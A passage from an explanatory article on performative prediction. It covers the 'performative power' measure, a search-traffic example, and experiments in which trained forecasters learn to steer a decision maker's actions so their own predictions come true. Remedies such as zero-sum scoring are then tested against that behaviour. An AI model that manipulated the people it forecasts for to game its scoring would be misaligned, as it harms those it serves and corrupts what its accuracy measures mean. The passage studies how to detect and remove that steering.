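Regulators can also ask how much damage a forecaster could do if it did try to steer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour or circumstances that a firm could cause with any action open to it. In symbols,

P = largest value, over all actions f, of the average of E( dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ) over all people u

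Here z(u) describes person u as things stand, z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm takes action f, and dist is the distance measure the investigator chooses. In the second town, changing the forecast from 0% to 100% raises the chance of a shortage from 24% to 64%, so the forecaster has 40 percentage points of influence over it.

Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of learning to predict them. A firm without performative power can improve its predictions only by studying people as they are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a firm with a lot of performative power can steer people towards outcomes more profitable for the firm. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it.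 Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave freely.

Researchers have measured part of this power for web search, using a browser extension that rearranged results. They found that consistently moving the top result down could divert up to 66% of its traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example in which 80% of a site's visitors come through Google, the site is in one of the top two places for 70% of those visits, and the average diversion is four fifths of 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

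Any single experiment gives only a lower limit on performative power, since the firm might have actions available with larger effects. The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence. An accurate flood warning and a false alarm both show great performative power if they cause people to leave a valley. The measure is most useful for deciding which forecasters are worth the effort of hidden answers or rival scoring, and a private weather app with 50 users probably isn't worth that effort.

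### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on these remedies is mathematical. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best-scoring forecasts without training a model, and Boeken and colleagues tested their error estimates on synthetic data.

Hudson trained small neural networks to make forecasts in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network with random settings determined the true odds, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training account for how each forecast would change the decision, which gave the networks every chance to learn to steer it.

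Without any remedy, the forecasters' predictions for the chosen actions became very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker did better.

In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training two slightly different versions of a network against each other removed the steering faster and more thoroughly than just taking away the reward for it. Training a network against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as taking away the reward. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the decision maker picks the action the two versions disagree about.

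These experiments show that the remedy can work when the incentive to steer is strong and explicit, but not how often a large language model would learn to steer without such an incentive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work on generative models by Pan and colleagues (2024) that comes closer, though it studied a different task from publishing forecasts. It found that a model's influence on its surroundings can encourage it to exploit its objective, with harmful side effects that tests of accuracy miss.

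Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by training a language model on the results of its own published forecasts. The readers could be paid or simulated, and their reactions would make a forecast of either 50% or 90% accurate once it was published. If models that start near 50% regularly end up announcing 90%, and do so more often than models retrained as if their forecasts didn't affect outcomes, then the scoring rule is leading models to influence what readers do.
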